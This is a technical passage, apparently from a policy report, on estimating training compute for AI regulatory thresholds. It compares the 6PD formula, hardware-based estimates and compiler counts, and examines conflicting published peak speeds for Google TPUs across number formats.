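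The methods are also less independent than they look. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from a research group that trains open models, equates 6PD with the speed the hardware actually achieves multiplied by time. A developer can therefore calculate utilisation by dividing 6PD by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. For the example run, that is 6.6 × 10^25 divided by 1.65 × 10^26, or 40%. Putting this 40% into the hardware-based formula will always give 6PD back, so comparing the two counts is informative only when the utilisation comes from another source.

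To reduce the gap, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within a factor of about 1.18 of that mean. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would change the result by about 1% in this case. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and lets providers choose either method. Since the average gap of 1.4 is roughly as large as the 30% margin, a developer close to a threshold could in many cases defend either figure.

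The two methods require different information from the developer. The hardware-based method needs the four inputs to the formula, including a record of utilisation throughout the run, and a company spending this much on computing will have them all. Detailed logs would be unwieldy, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

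The method covers any training technique, including those that involve many forward passes for each update, but it can't separate the operations by technique. If two programs share a GPU, monitoring tools can't divide its utilisation between them. The method also misses work on machines the developer doesn't control, such as when the developer pays to use another company's model over the internet.

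The architecture-based method requires the number of active parameters and the number of tokens in each phase of training. Including the lengths of the texts makes the figure more precise. Companies often treat these numbers as trade secrets because they would help a competitor reproduce the model. The method is useful before training begins because the plan already includes the parameter and token counts, whereas the developer has to forecast utilisation.

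Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any technique and reveals less about the model. Their case is weaker when the developer designed the chip. The formula 6PD doesn't depend on the chip, so it gives the same answer for a TPU, a GPU or an accelerator whose specifications nobody outside the company has seen. A developer can therefore give a regulator a total without disclosing the chip's peak speed.

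### Counts from the compiler

Developers can also have software count the operations. A compiler translates the code engineers write into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler for TPUs is XLA, which also works for GPUs and ordinary processors. XLA needs the size of every matrix in a program to translate it, and it can use those sizes to calculate the number of operations before the program runs. A discussion among XLA's developers describes a component that adds up the computation required by a program's operations.

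*Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, in the JAX manual, gives a small example, a program that calculates 2x + y. JAX turns the program into a list of operations, and XLA compiles the list. The engineer then requests the operation count and gets 2.0 FLOP, for one multiplication and one addition.

The same request works for a training step, in which the program processes a batch of tokens and updates the parameters once. If each step of the example run covers 4 million tokens, the run has 10 million steps, and the count should be about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per step across the pod. Multiplying the count per step by the number of steps gives the total. Researchers already use the compiler's counts on a smaller scale. *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that try to speed up TPU code, divides XLA's count by the measured running time and then by the chip's peak speed to find what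 fraction of that peak the code reaches.

This approach avoids several errors described above because the compiler's count accounts for the attention operations, the frozen layers and the experts' actual sizes, so nobody has to remember to correct for them. However, counting tools follow different conventions. XLA counts the two integer operations in the 2x + y example as FLOP. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), a comparison of methods for data in tables, uses its own counter, which ignores integer operations and would report zero for the same program. Zero fits the AI Act's definition, which covers only floating-point operations, and two fits SB 53's, which also covers integer operations. The difference should be small for a language model trained in a floating-point format.

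That counter also multiplies the operations inside a loop by the number of times the loop runs. This is essential for large models, where one piece of code may handle every layer in turn. A tool that counted the loop once would miss 63 of the 64 layers in the model described above.

JAX's estimate also depends on whether the engineer requests it before or after compilation. Compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, and a note in JAX's source code warns that these changes "may drastically affect the cost". The estimate made after compilation is closer to what the chips do, but the law does not always require a count of what the chips do.

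One reason the two counts differ is that training programs often repeat work to save memory. According to How To Scale Your Model, a 64-layer model with a width of 8,192 would need about 84 terabytes to keep all the intermediate results for a batch of 4 million tokens. Developers keep some and have the chips recalculate the rest during the backward pass. The compiled program contains the repeated operations, but the Commission lets providers leave them out. Chips may also duplicate each other's work when engineers split a multiplication across only part of a group and the remaining chips repeat it. A count of everything the hardware did would include every copy.

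Engineers can also get counts from a running program. When they record a trace of a job on TPUs, XLA attaches the number of model operations to events in the trace. According to CCL-Bench 1.0, these figures are already totals for all the chips in the run. Multiplying them by the number of chips would overstate the count, by a factor of 9,216 in a run on that many chips. An error that large would be noticed, but a mistake over whether an Ironwood chip counts as one device or two would be easier to miss.

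JAX's developers describe the compiler's cost estimates as an aid for inspection and debugging. They don't promise that the estimates will stay the same across versions, types of chip or even days, and some systems may not provide them at all. Epoch AI has found that tools for counting operations can be very inaccurate because they ignore operations they don't recognise. A developer that bases a legal notice on a compiler's count should therefore record the software version and compare the count with 6PD. If the two differ greatly for reasons other than long texts, recalculation or duplicated work, one of them is probably wrong.

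## Where peak speed figures for custom chips come from

The hardware-based formula requires a chip's peak speed, which its designers calculate rather than measure, using the number of arithmetic circuits and the rate at which they run. A developer that uses GPUs can look up this figure in a datasheet. For a custom accelerator, it may come from customer documentation, an engineering paper, a conference slide, an advertisement or an analyst's guess, and figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of two or more.

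The effect of choosing one peak figure over another depends on the utilisation used with it. The Ironwood chips in the example average 923 TFLOP/s, which is 40% of Google's 16-bit peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s or 20% of its 8-bit peak of 4,614. Either peak gives the correct total of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP when multiplied by its matching utilisation. A developer that multiplied the 8-bit peak by 40% would get 1.3 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above California's threshold. Outsiders are more exposed to this error because they usually have to assume a utilisation, so a mistake in the peak carries directly into their estimate.

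### How a peak is calculated

Most of a TPU's arithmetic happens in its matrix units, which are square grids of circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a grid of 128 by 128 circuits that, at full load, multiplies an 8 × 128 block of data by a 128 × 128 block of parameters every eight clock cycles. (A 1 GHz chip runs a billion cycles a second.) That takes 131,072 multiply-and-adds, or 16,384 per cycle, so each of the grid's 16,384 circuits completes one per cycle.

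The peak follows from this:

peak speed = circuits per die × 2 × clock rate × number of compute dies

The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one chip package can contain several.

Google has published every input needed to calculate the peak speed of TPU v4, which it put into service in 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the chip's engineers, reports that the chip has two cores, each with four matrix units of 128 × 128 circuits, and a clock rate of 1.05 GHz. The cores share a single die.

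Circuits: 2 × 4 × 128 × 128 = 131,072

Peak: 131,072 × 2 × 1.05 × 10^9 × 1 = 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 275 TFLOP/s

The paper lists the same peak, 275 TFLOP/s. This calculation also matches its figure for the previous generation, TPU v3. That chip had half as many matrix circuits and a clock rate of 0.94 GHz, which gives 123 TFLOP/s.

The calculation leaves out the vector units, which handle smaller jobs such as adding two lists of numbers. TPU v4 has 4,096 vector circuits. If each does one operation per cycle, they raise the total by about 4 TFLOP/s, or less than 2%. This error matters little compared with the others in this section.

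Google publishes fewer inputs for its later chips. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists two cores, four matrix units per core and a peak of 459 TFLOP/s, but no clock rate. If the matrix units are still 128 × 128, as *How To Scale Your Model* indicates, the clock rate must be 1.75 GHz. The analysis site XPU.pub gives the same rate in *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*. A clock rate calculated from the published peak cannot be used to confirm that peak.

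For Trillium, the sixth generation, the published peak doesn't match the published hardware details. Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists one core with two 256 × 256 matrix units and a peak of 918 TFLOP/s. Reaching that peak with two units would take a clock rate of 3.5 GHz, twice that of v5p. Four units at 1.75 GHz would give almost exactly 918 TFLOP/s, so the documentation probably undercounts the matrix units or counts them in some other way. Calculating the peak from two units at v5p's clock rate would give half the published figure.

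Ironwood is harder still. Soon after Google announced it, XPU.pub inferred that the chip had 256 × 256 matrix units and a clock rate of 1.1 GHz. The size is plausible because *TPUv7 Ironwood*, an entry in the research firm SemiAnalysis' glossary, gives the same one. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google also describes the registers that hold data for the chip's calculations as growing from 8 × 128 to 16 × 256 numbers. The clock rate is doubtful because, with four matrix units per core, XPU.pub's inputs give only 1,153 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, half of what Google documents.

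XPU.pub seems to have miscounted the gain from 8-bit numbers. According to its article, Google fits two 8-bit circuits into the space of each 16-bit one, which would double the speed. But the article then treats the result as a 512 × 512 grid, which has four times as many circuits as a 256 × 256 one. With that overestimate, a clock rate of 1.1 GHz gives the right 8-bit peak but the wrong 16-bit one. To reach the 16-bit peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s with eight 256 × 256 units, the chip would have to run at 2.2 GHz. Sixteen units at 1.1 GHz would reach the same peak, so the published figure isn't enough to tell which is right.

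### Who stands behind a figure

A peer-reviewed paper by a chip's own engineers is the best source when it gives the inputs to the peak speed calculation, as Jouppi and colleagues do, because any reader can repeat the calculation. The engineers also put their names to it, and outside reviewers have read it, although they don't test the chip. The drawback is that these papers come out late. Google's engineers say the company traditionally writes them once a system is running production work, and the one on TPU v4 appeared three years after the chip entered service.

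**Customer documentation.** For a chip that companies can rent now, the cloud provider's documentation is usually the best source, because it lists peaks by number format and the provider stands behind it as the seller. Customers can also test a documented peak by timing a large matrix multiplication. A result above the peak would prove the figure too low. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, TPUs reach about 95% of their claimed peak in normal use, while Nvidia's H100 and B200 reach 80–85%, so a good test on a TPU should come close to the documented figure. Such a test could have settled the dispute over Ironwood's 16-bit peak, because a chip limited to 1,153 TFLOP/s could not run at 2,000.

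JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference*, written for low-level TPU programmers, is a useful supplement. JAX's developers generate its table from values built into the software. The table separates 8-bit integers from 8-bit floating-point numbers, which trade tables often merge.

**Conference slides.** *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) is a slide presentation given in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies describe new processors. It labels the Ironwood chip's 4,614 TFLOP/s peak as FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Named engineers vouch for the figure, but the text gives no clock rate or matrix-unit size, so a reader can't reproduce it.

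Launch posts are marketing, and companies choose the numbers in them for comparison with rivals. The main text of Google's *Ironwood* (2025) gives a peak of 4,614 TFLOP/s per chip without naming the number format, and only the captions mention FP8. Google also claims that a full pod has more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer, but El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes much more work per operation.

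Analysts' inferences can be useful when a company publishes no figure, but only the analyst vouches for them. In the Ironwood case, an inference matched one published peak and missed another by half.

A compiled dataset is only as reliable as its sources. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* takes computing performance from hardware datasheets and often leaves columns empty where information is unavailable. The Next Platform's *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* fills the gaps in its TPU table with estimates marked in bold red italics, but a reader who copies a number into a spreadsheet may lose the formatting. The academic survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Google's peak figures for Ironwood and includes their number formats, so it is a safer reference than the launch post but no more independent.

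The maker publishes the papers, documentation, slides and launch posts that give a custom chip's peak speed. If Google's slides and documentation agree on a TPU's peak, that doesn't confirm the figure, because both come from Google. Only a customer's timing test provides independent evidence, and it requires a chip that customers can rent.

### Peaks for recent chips

The table lists each chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s. For the Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei chips, it gives the rounded figures the makers announced, which are precise enough for a rough estimate but not for a legal notice.

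| Chip | Peak speed and format | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 459 in BF16; 459 in FP8 | Google Cloud documentation |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 918 in BF16; 918 in FP8 | Google Cloud documentation |
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2,307 in BF16; 4,614 in FP8 | Google Cloud documentation |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 in FP4; no 16-bit or 8-bit figure given | Google's technical post of April 2026 |
| Trainium2 | About 1,300 in FP8 | Amazon's announcement |
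| Trainium3 | About 2,520 in FP8 | Amazon's announcement |
| Maia 200 | More than 5,000 in FP8; more than 10,000 in FP4 | Microsoft's announcement |
| Ascend 910C | About 800 in FP16 | Huawei's 2025 roadmap |
| Ascend 950 | About 1,000 in FP8; about 2,000 in FP4 | Huawei's 2025 roadmap |

The largest published figures for newer chips tend to be in shorter number formats, such as FP8 for Ironwood and FP4 for TPU 8t. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, and a chip can usually process shorter numbers faster. Ranking these chips by their largest published figure would therefore mix 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit speeds. Which formats the law counts, and which format's peak a developer should use, are separate questions.

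TPU 8t has the biggest gap. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives its peak only in FP4 and explains that native support for that format doubles the speed of the matrix units. If that means double the FP8 speed, the FP8 peak is 6,300 TFLOP/s. If the 16-bit peak is half of that, as on Ironwood, it is 3,150 TFLOP/s. Both steps are guesses. At that speed, the chip would be about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood, compared with 2.7 times going by the headline numbers.

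Comparisons of whole pods also mix number formats. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips a peak of 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP4, which is 2.8 times Ironwood's pod figure of 4.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP8. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, advertises "nearly 3x the compute performance per pod", which is consistent with comparing FP4 to FP8. An estimator who multiplied an Ironwood figure by three would probably overstate TPU 8t's 16-bit speed by a factor of about two.

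### Conflicts between published figures

Ironwood's peak speed is 4,614 teraFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,307 teraFLOP/s in BF16. Confusion arises when a launch article omits the number format.

Google's claim that Ironwood has more than ten times the computing power of v5p holds in FP8, but in BF16 Ironwood is only five times as fast. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's slides make the claim next to Ironwood's FP8 peak of 4,614 teraflops, which is ten times v5p's 459. The v5p figure is no higher in FP8 than in BF16 because the chip's hardware has no special support for FP8.

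Google lists a peak of 459 TFLOP/s for its TPU v5p chip in both BF16 and FP8, while trade tables often give 918 for 8-bit work. The two 8-bit figures differ because 918 is for INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers. JAX's table lists 459 trillion INT8 operations a second for each v5p core, or 918 trillion for the two cores on a chip, and lists no FP8 speed. In a caption in its launch post for Ironwood, Google describes the FP8 peaks for v4 and v5p as "emulated", meaning that software imitates a format the hardware doesn't support.

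Trade tables obscure this distinction when they combine the two formats. Wccftech's *Google Announces Its Next-Gen Cloud TPU v5p AI Accelerator Chips* correctly labelled 918 as INT8 when v5p came out. Jain's later *Google Ironwood TPU*, written for the technology site StorageReview, has a table that puts INT8 and FP8 on one line. That line gives v5p 918 for both formats, marked as an unofficial calculation, and Trillium 1,836, unmarked. Google lists 1,836 only for INT8, and its FP8 figure for Trillium is 918. A reader who took Jain's line as a floating-point peak would be off by a factor of two for either chip.

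*Enabling next-generation AI workloads* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer), the chip's launch post, describes v5p as having "more than 2X" the FLOP/s of TPU v4 but gives no peak figure in its text. Doubling v4's 275 TFLOP/s gives 550, which is 20% above the documented 459. The actual ratio is 1.7 in BF16 and 3.3 in INT8, so no format in the published tables gives a factor of two. *How To Scale Your Model* rounds v5p up to 500 TFLOP/s in its text and gives 459 in its table. Rounding like this is harmless in a textbook exercise, but it could use up much of the 30% error that the Commission allows.

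Jouppi and colleagues list a peak of 123 TFLOP/s for TPU v3, which matches the result calculated from their clock rate and circuit count. JAX lists 70 TFLOP/s per core, or 140 per chip, and How To Scale Your Model also gives 140. The higher figure would need a clock rate of about 1.07 GHz instead of 0.94. Neither JAX nor How To Scale Your Model explains the 14% difference. The 123 figure should take precedence because readers can check the arithmetic behind it. TPU v3 is too old to matter for most current models, but even documents by Google engineers can give different figures for a chip that has been in use for years.

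Google designed TPU 8i mainly for running finished models and for refinement after the main training run. Gupta and Mugazambi give its peak speed as 10,100 TFLOP/s in FP4. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, which is also about 10,100 TFLOP/s per chip. One of the precision labels must be wrong, and it is probably heise online's. The article also describes TPU 8t, at 12,600 TFLOP/s in FP4, as about 25% faster than TPU 8i, which is true only if both figures are in FP4.

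A published peak speed may cover one compute die or the whole chip. Each of Ironwood's two compute dies holds one core. JAX lists speeds per core, so its BF16 figure for Ironwood is 1,155 TFLOP/s, while Google Cloud's 2,307 covers the whole chip. A developer that used the per-core figure for each of the example run's 9,216 chips would report 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.6 × 10^25. XPU.pub's inputs happen to give about 1,153 TFLOP/s for the whole chip, so an analyst could find two sources that seem to agree on the wrong figure. Doubling the per-core figure would be wrong for the newer TPU 8t, which has a single compute die, according to heise online.

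Counting sparsity can double a chip's advertised peak speed, and BIS wanted companies to leave it out of a cluster's maximum speed. Nvidia's headline 16-bit figure for the H100 is 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity, twice the 989 that the Commission used for its Model H example. Custom chips can have sparse peaks too. In 2024, Meta listed its MTIA accelerator at 354 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 708 trillion with sparsity.

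TPU v4's figure is dense, meaning that it includes multiplications by zero. The chip's circuits and clock rate account for the whole figure, so it can't include a sparsity multiplier. Google Cloud's tables for the later TPUs don't list a separate sparse peak. They do list SparseCores, which are small processors that fetch entries from very large tables, mainly for recommendation systems. SparseCores don't raise the speed of the matrix units by skipping zeros.

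**Boost and sustained clocks.** A chip's clock rate can vary while it works. Nvidia calculates the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s at its "boost" rate of 1.41 GHz. At the chip's base rate of 1.095 GHz, the peak would be 242 TFLOP/s. Jouppi and colleagues measured an A100 at an average of 1.28 GHz while it trained BERT, an older language model, because Nvidia's software was limiting its power use. At that rate the A100 could do at most 283 TFLOP/s, 9% less than its datasheet peak.

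For TPU v4 the engineers list a single clock rate, so the problem doesn't arise in the same form. Ironwood, however, adjusts its voltage and clock rate to save energy, according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, and Google Cloud doesn't specify the clock rate behind its 2,307 TFLOP/s. A developer can still use that figure safely if it measures utilisation against the same figure, because a slower clock then shows up as lower utilisation. But if it measures utilisation against the chip's peak at its actual clock rate and then multiplies by the boost peak, it can overstate the total. For an A100 running at the rate the engineers measured, the overstatement would be 10%.

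### Chips that nobody can rent

A company that uses its accelerators only in-house has no customers to write documentation for, but it may still publish their peak speeds. Google's first TPU only ran trained models and nobody outside Google could rent it, but Google's engineers later described it in a paper. Meta doesn't rent out MTIA either, yet it has published peak speeds for it. One reason Google publishes, according to Jouppi and colleagues, is that working towards a prestigious publication makes the architects of the next chip reflect on the last one. A company that didn't value that benefit could keep everything secret, and no law on compute thresholds requires it to publish a chip's speed.

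A company can use a chip privately for months before renting it out. When Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy gave their talk, Google was already deploying Ironwood at large scale, but cloud customers were still waiting for it. The launch post four months earlier had at least given outsiders Ironwood's 8-bit peak. The technical post on TPU 8t gave only the FP4 peak, and Google Cloud's product page still described the chip as "coming soon" in August 2026. If Google trained a model on TPU 8t before then, outsiders relying on those two pages would have had to guess its 16-bit peak.

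A developer could probably use an internal figure in a notice to the Commission. The guidelines leave the method to the provider's judgement, and requiring a published peak would make the formula unusable for a private chip. SB 53 sets no counting method, so it doesn't rule out an internal figure either. An internal figure may also be more accurate than a public one, because the developer's engineers know what clock rate the chips ran at.

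Nobody outside the company can compare the developer's peak speed figure with anything. The developer can reduce this problem by submitting the number of circuits, the clock rate, the number of dies and the number format along with the peak. It can also confirm that it measured utilisation against the same peak. An official could then repeat the calculation in a minute, as any reader can for TPU v4. Circuit counts and clock rates may be trade secrets, but Google has published both for older chips, and they reveal nothing about the model. A developer that refused to disclose them could use the architecture-based method instead.

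## Number formats and which operations count

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and most training runs use several formats at once. A developer that calculates operations from the number of chips and hours used therefore has to know which peak speed to use. It also has to know whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, and whether integer arithmetic counts at all.

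### How training mixes formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets how large the number is, and a fraction that holds its digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, so it covers the same range of sizes with fewer digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. FP8 has two versions. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, and E5M2 has 5 and 2. INT8 has no exponent. It holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software keeps a separate scale factor for each group of them.

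Mixed-precision training uses short formats for most of the arithmetic and longer ones where rounding would cause harmful errors, such as when updating the parameters. Each update changes a parameter by a tiny amount, which a short format could round away.

| Step | Typical format |
|---|---|
| Storing and updating the parameters | FP32 or BF16 |
| Normalisation and other sensitive steps | FP32 or BF16 |
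| Matrix multiplications in most layers | BF16, FP8 or INT8; FP4 in recent research |
| Matrix multiplications in layers that tolerate rounding badly | BF16 |

The *Quantization* page in the manual for MaxText, Google's open-source training program, describes how 8-bit training works. The program converts a layer's parameters and inputs to 8 bits, multiplies them, and converts the result back to a longer format. It applies each update to a high-precision copy of the parameters. Google's recipe for fine-tuning DeepSeek V3 this way uses E4M3 for the parameters and the layers' inputs. It uses the wider-range E5M2 for the error signals of the backward pass, which tend to vary more in size.

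Developers use shorter number formats for the matrix multiplications because these operations make up nearly all the arithmetic. In a layer with 16,384 inputs, the width of the model in the example run, each output takes 32,768 operations. Adding another number to that output takes one more operation, and normalising it takes a few. Even ten extra operations per output would add only 0.03%. Erben and colleagues therefore advise developers to ignore the steps done in FP32 and use the chip's peak speed for the format of the matrix multiplications.

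This advice is harder to follow when the matrix multiplications don't all use the same format. In *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model on consumer graphics cards, FP8 operations made up 72% of the computation. Only the layers that multiply inputs by parameters ran in FP8, so the rest presumably included the part of attention that multiplies tokens' representations by one another. On Ironwood chips, a run with that split would have a combined peak of about 3,600 TFLOP/s, between the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. The developer can avoid calculating this combined peak by measuring utilisation against one format's peak throughout and using that same peak in the formula.

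### Why fewer bits mean more speed

Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up much less silicon. Memory and internal wiring also move a fixed number of bits per second, so they can carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Halving the number of bits per value therefore typically doubles peak speed, as it does on Ironwood, but only if the chip has circuits for the shorter format. v5p and Trillium lack them for FP8.

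TPU 8t extends this doubling to FP4. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, FP4 also eases the memory bottleneck because each parameter takes fewer bits to move. Google also enlarged the chip's vector units so they can convert numbers between formats while the matrix units keep multiplying.

Training speeds up less than the peak rate does because these conversions take time. *Puro-2B* reports that FP8 raised training throughput by a factor of 1.36, although doubling the speed of 72% of the work would have raised it by a factor of 1.56. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), which tries to get some of FP4's benefits on chips without FP4 circuits, warns that converting between formats takes time and memory and reduces accuracy.

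### The equal-count rule

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". An FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one, whichever method the provider uses.

The number format doesn't change the total FLOP for a fixed model and a fixed amount of text. Training 275 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in either BF16 or FP8, though the FP8 run finishes sooner. But a developer that has a pod for 90 days may use the extra speed to train a larger model or process more text, which raises the total.

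Suppose the developer in the example run switched to FP8 and reached 40% of the FP8 peak, the same share as before. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 7 days instead of 14, and California's after 68 days instead of 136. Its 90-day total would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. With the smaller gain that *Puro-2B* reports, the 90-day total would be 9.0 × 10^25, and the run would need about 100 days to reach California's threshold. The same chips running for 90 days could therefore put a model above or below 10^26, depending on how well the developer's software handles 8-bit numbers.

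The Commission's Model H example uses 989 TFLOP/s, the H100's 16-bit peak, without stating which format the developer used for training. If the developer trained in FP8 and reached 50% of the chip's FP8 peak, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the Commission's figure. The 16-bit assumption was reasonable for an illustration, since Erben and colleagues described FP16 as the industry standard in 2025, at least among developers that publish their methods. But a provider that uses 989 TFLOP/s in its own calculation for an FP8 run could report half its true total.

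### Matching the peak to the utilisation

The developer can calculate the correct total for the example run, which trains in BF16, from either Ironwood's BF16 peak or its FP8 peak, provided it uses the utilisation measured against that same peak. Combining one format's peak with the other's utilisation can double or halve the total.

| Peak used | Utilisation used | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
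| 2,307 (BF16) | 40%, measured against BF16 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Correct |
| 4,614 (FP8) | 20%, measured against FP8 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Correct |
| 4,614 (FP8) | 40%, measured against BF16 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Double; above California's threshold |
| 2,307 (BF16) | 20%, measured against FP8 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Half |

The mistake in the third row could easily happen inside a company. Engineers who train in BF16 would normally measure utilisation against the BF16 peak, but if the compliance staff took the chip's speed from a launch post, they would find 4,614.

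An outsider who doesn't know the run's utilisation has to assume a range. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as typical for language models. With the BF16 peak, that range gives 3.3 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the example run, all below California's threshold. With the FP8 peak, it gives 6.6 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the outsider can't tell whether the model is above the threshold.

A developer that trains in FP8 can still use the BF16 peak if it also measures utilisation against that peak. Utilisation can then exceed 100%. For example, a run at 60% of Ironwood's FP8 peak is at 120% of its BF16 peak, and multiplying 120% by the BF16 peak of 2,307 teraFLOP/s gives the right speed.

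Monitoring tools can't separate two programs that share a chip, even if one trains in FP16 while the other runs a finished model in FP8. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed in the shortest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. It could double the total for a BF16 run on Ironwood chips that share time with an FP8 job, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 30% margin. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs, so the conflict may seldom arise. When one program changes format partway through, they recommend calculating each phase with the peak speed of its own format.

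### Whole-number arithmetic

The thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 include integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. The difference could matter for Google's chips because developers have trained language models on them in INT8.

Google's Accurate Quantized Training (AQT) software library replaces a program's matrix multiplications with versions that use shorter numbers. Google Cloud used it in November 2023 for a training job on more than 50,000 TPU v5e chips, a smaller relative of v5p. In an account reproduced in AIPressRoom's *the world's largest distributed LLM training job on TPU v5e*, Google Cloud reported a training speedup of 1.2 to 1.4 times, well short of the doubling in peak speed.

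In this kind of training, the chip multiplies whole numbers, but the layers' inputs and outputs are floating-point numbers. If the AI Act counts only floating-point arithmetic, most of the work might not count. If the example run did 85% of its 6.6 × 10^25 operations in INT8 and the rest in BF16, only 9.9 × 10^24 would be floating-point, just below the EU threshold.

I doubt that reading would succeed.

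The Act's threshold is an amount of computation "measured in" floating-point operations, which can mean that the FLOP is the unit for all training arithmetic, whatever its format. INT8 integers also represent floating-point values, with scale factors to convert them. The Commission's guidelines support this reading. They tell providers to count "all operations" and let them use the formula 6PD, which gives the same total for INT8 as for BF16. But the sentence about counting operations equally mentions only floating-point precision, and the guidelines are not binding. A provider that left out its INT8 operations would be taking a legal risk, and the Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

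The gap matters most for older chips. On v5p and Trillium, INT8 doubles the peak speed and FP8 doesn't, so developers who want faster training have a reason to use INT8. Ironwood runs FP8 at full 8-bit speed, and FP8 operations are floating-point under any reading. Google's *AQT* page now carries an end-of-life notice and directs users to Qwix, a newer library that supports both INT8 and FP8.

### What low-precision operations are worth

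Counting all operations equally makes sense if a model gains about as much from an operation in a short format as from one in a long format. Erben and colleagues argue that it does, saying that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations.

The results for 8 bits are similar. *Puro-2B* compares FP8 with BF16 at five model sizes and finds that FP8 raises the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.0031 to 0.0039. Adjusting for that lowers its estimate of the throughput gain only slightly, from 1.36 to 1.34. Wang, in *620 Int8 Training*, tested INT8 on 256 TPU v5e chips with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and found a loss within 1% of the baseline. Utilisation was 60% with INT8 and 57% without. INT8 made training only about 5% faster if both percentages refer to the BF16 peak, but more than twice as fast if each refers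 to its own format's peak. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format's peak it refers to.

Four-bit training is newer. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, claims accuracy comparable to FP8 over several trillion tokens with NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% and 0.81% higher, respectively, than for BF16 versions. These results required keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When they ran every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens.

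Closing a 1% gap in loss can take considerably more than 1% extra training compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The models were also small. The 8-billion-parameter one took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/200 of the EU threshold. Problems with short formats can also appear late in training. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. The check on Google's FP8 recipe for DeepSeek V3 covered about 2.5 billion tokens, which by that standard is too few to show much about a full training run.

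Leading developers rarely publish the details of their training, so it is unclear how much frontier training uses these formats. Nvidia's report calls FP8 a popular format for training language models, and *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* calls low precision a standard technique. Both papers come from researchers who work on low-precision training, and neither measures how common it is. It would be unsafe to assume either that a large run in 2026 used BF16 throughout or that it used FP4 because the chip supports it.

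### One bit, and counting by energy

The annex to the study by Erben and colleagues contains the same equal-count rule as the Commission's guidelines. Earlier in the study, however, they depart from this rule, suggesting that the coefficient in the formula 6PD could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a type of network whose parameters take one bit each.

The 0.16 comes from energy use. A multiplication and an addition in FP16 together take 7.66 picojoules (5.21 and 2.45). The BitNet equivalents take 0.20 (0.06 and 0.14), about 38 times less. Dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

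This calculation measures the energy the operations use, while the annex counts the operations. In the study's breakdown, BitNet still does one multiplication and one addition wherever an FP16 model does, so the coefficient should stay at 6 under the equal-count rule. The energy argument would also justify a discount for FP8, which the annex rules out. On the example run, a coefficient of 0.16 would cut the total from 6.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and take the model below the EU threshold. The Commission adopted the equal-count rule without an energy discount, so the guidelines give providers no basis for using one.

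### Counting bits in export controls

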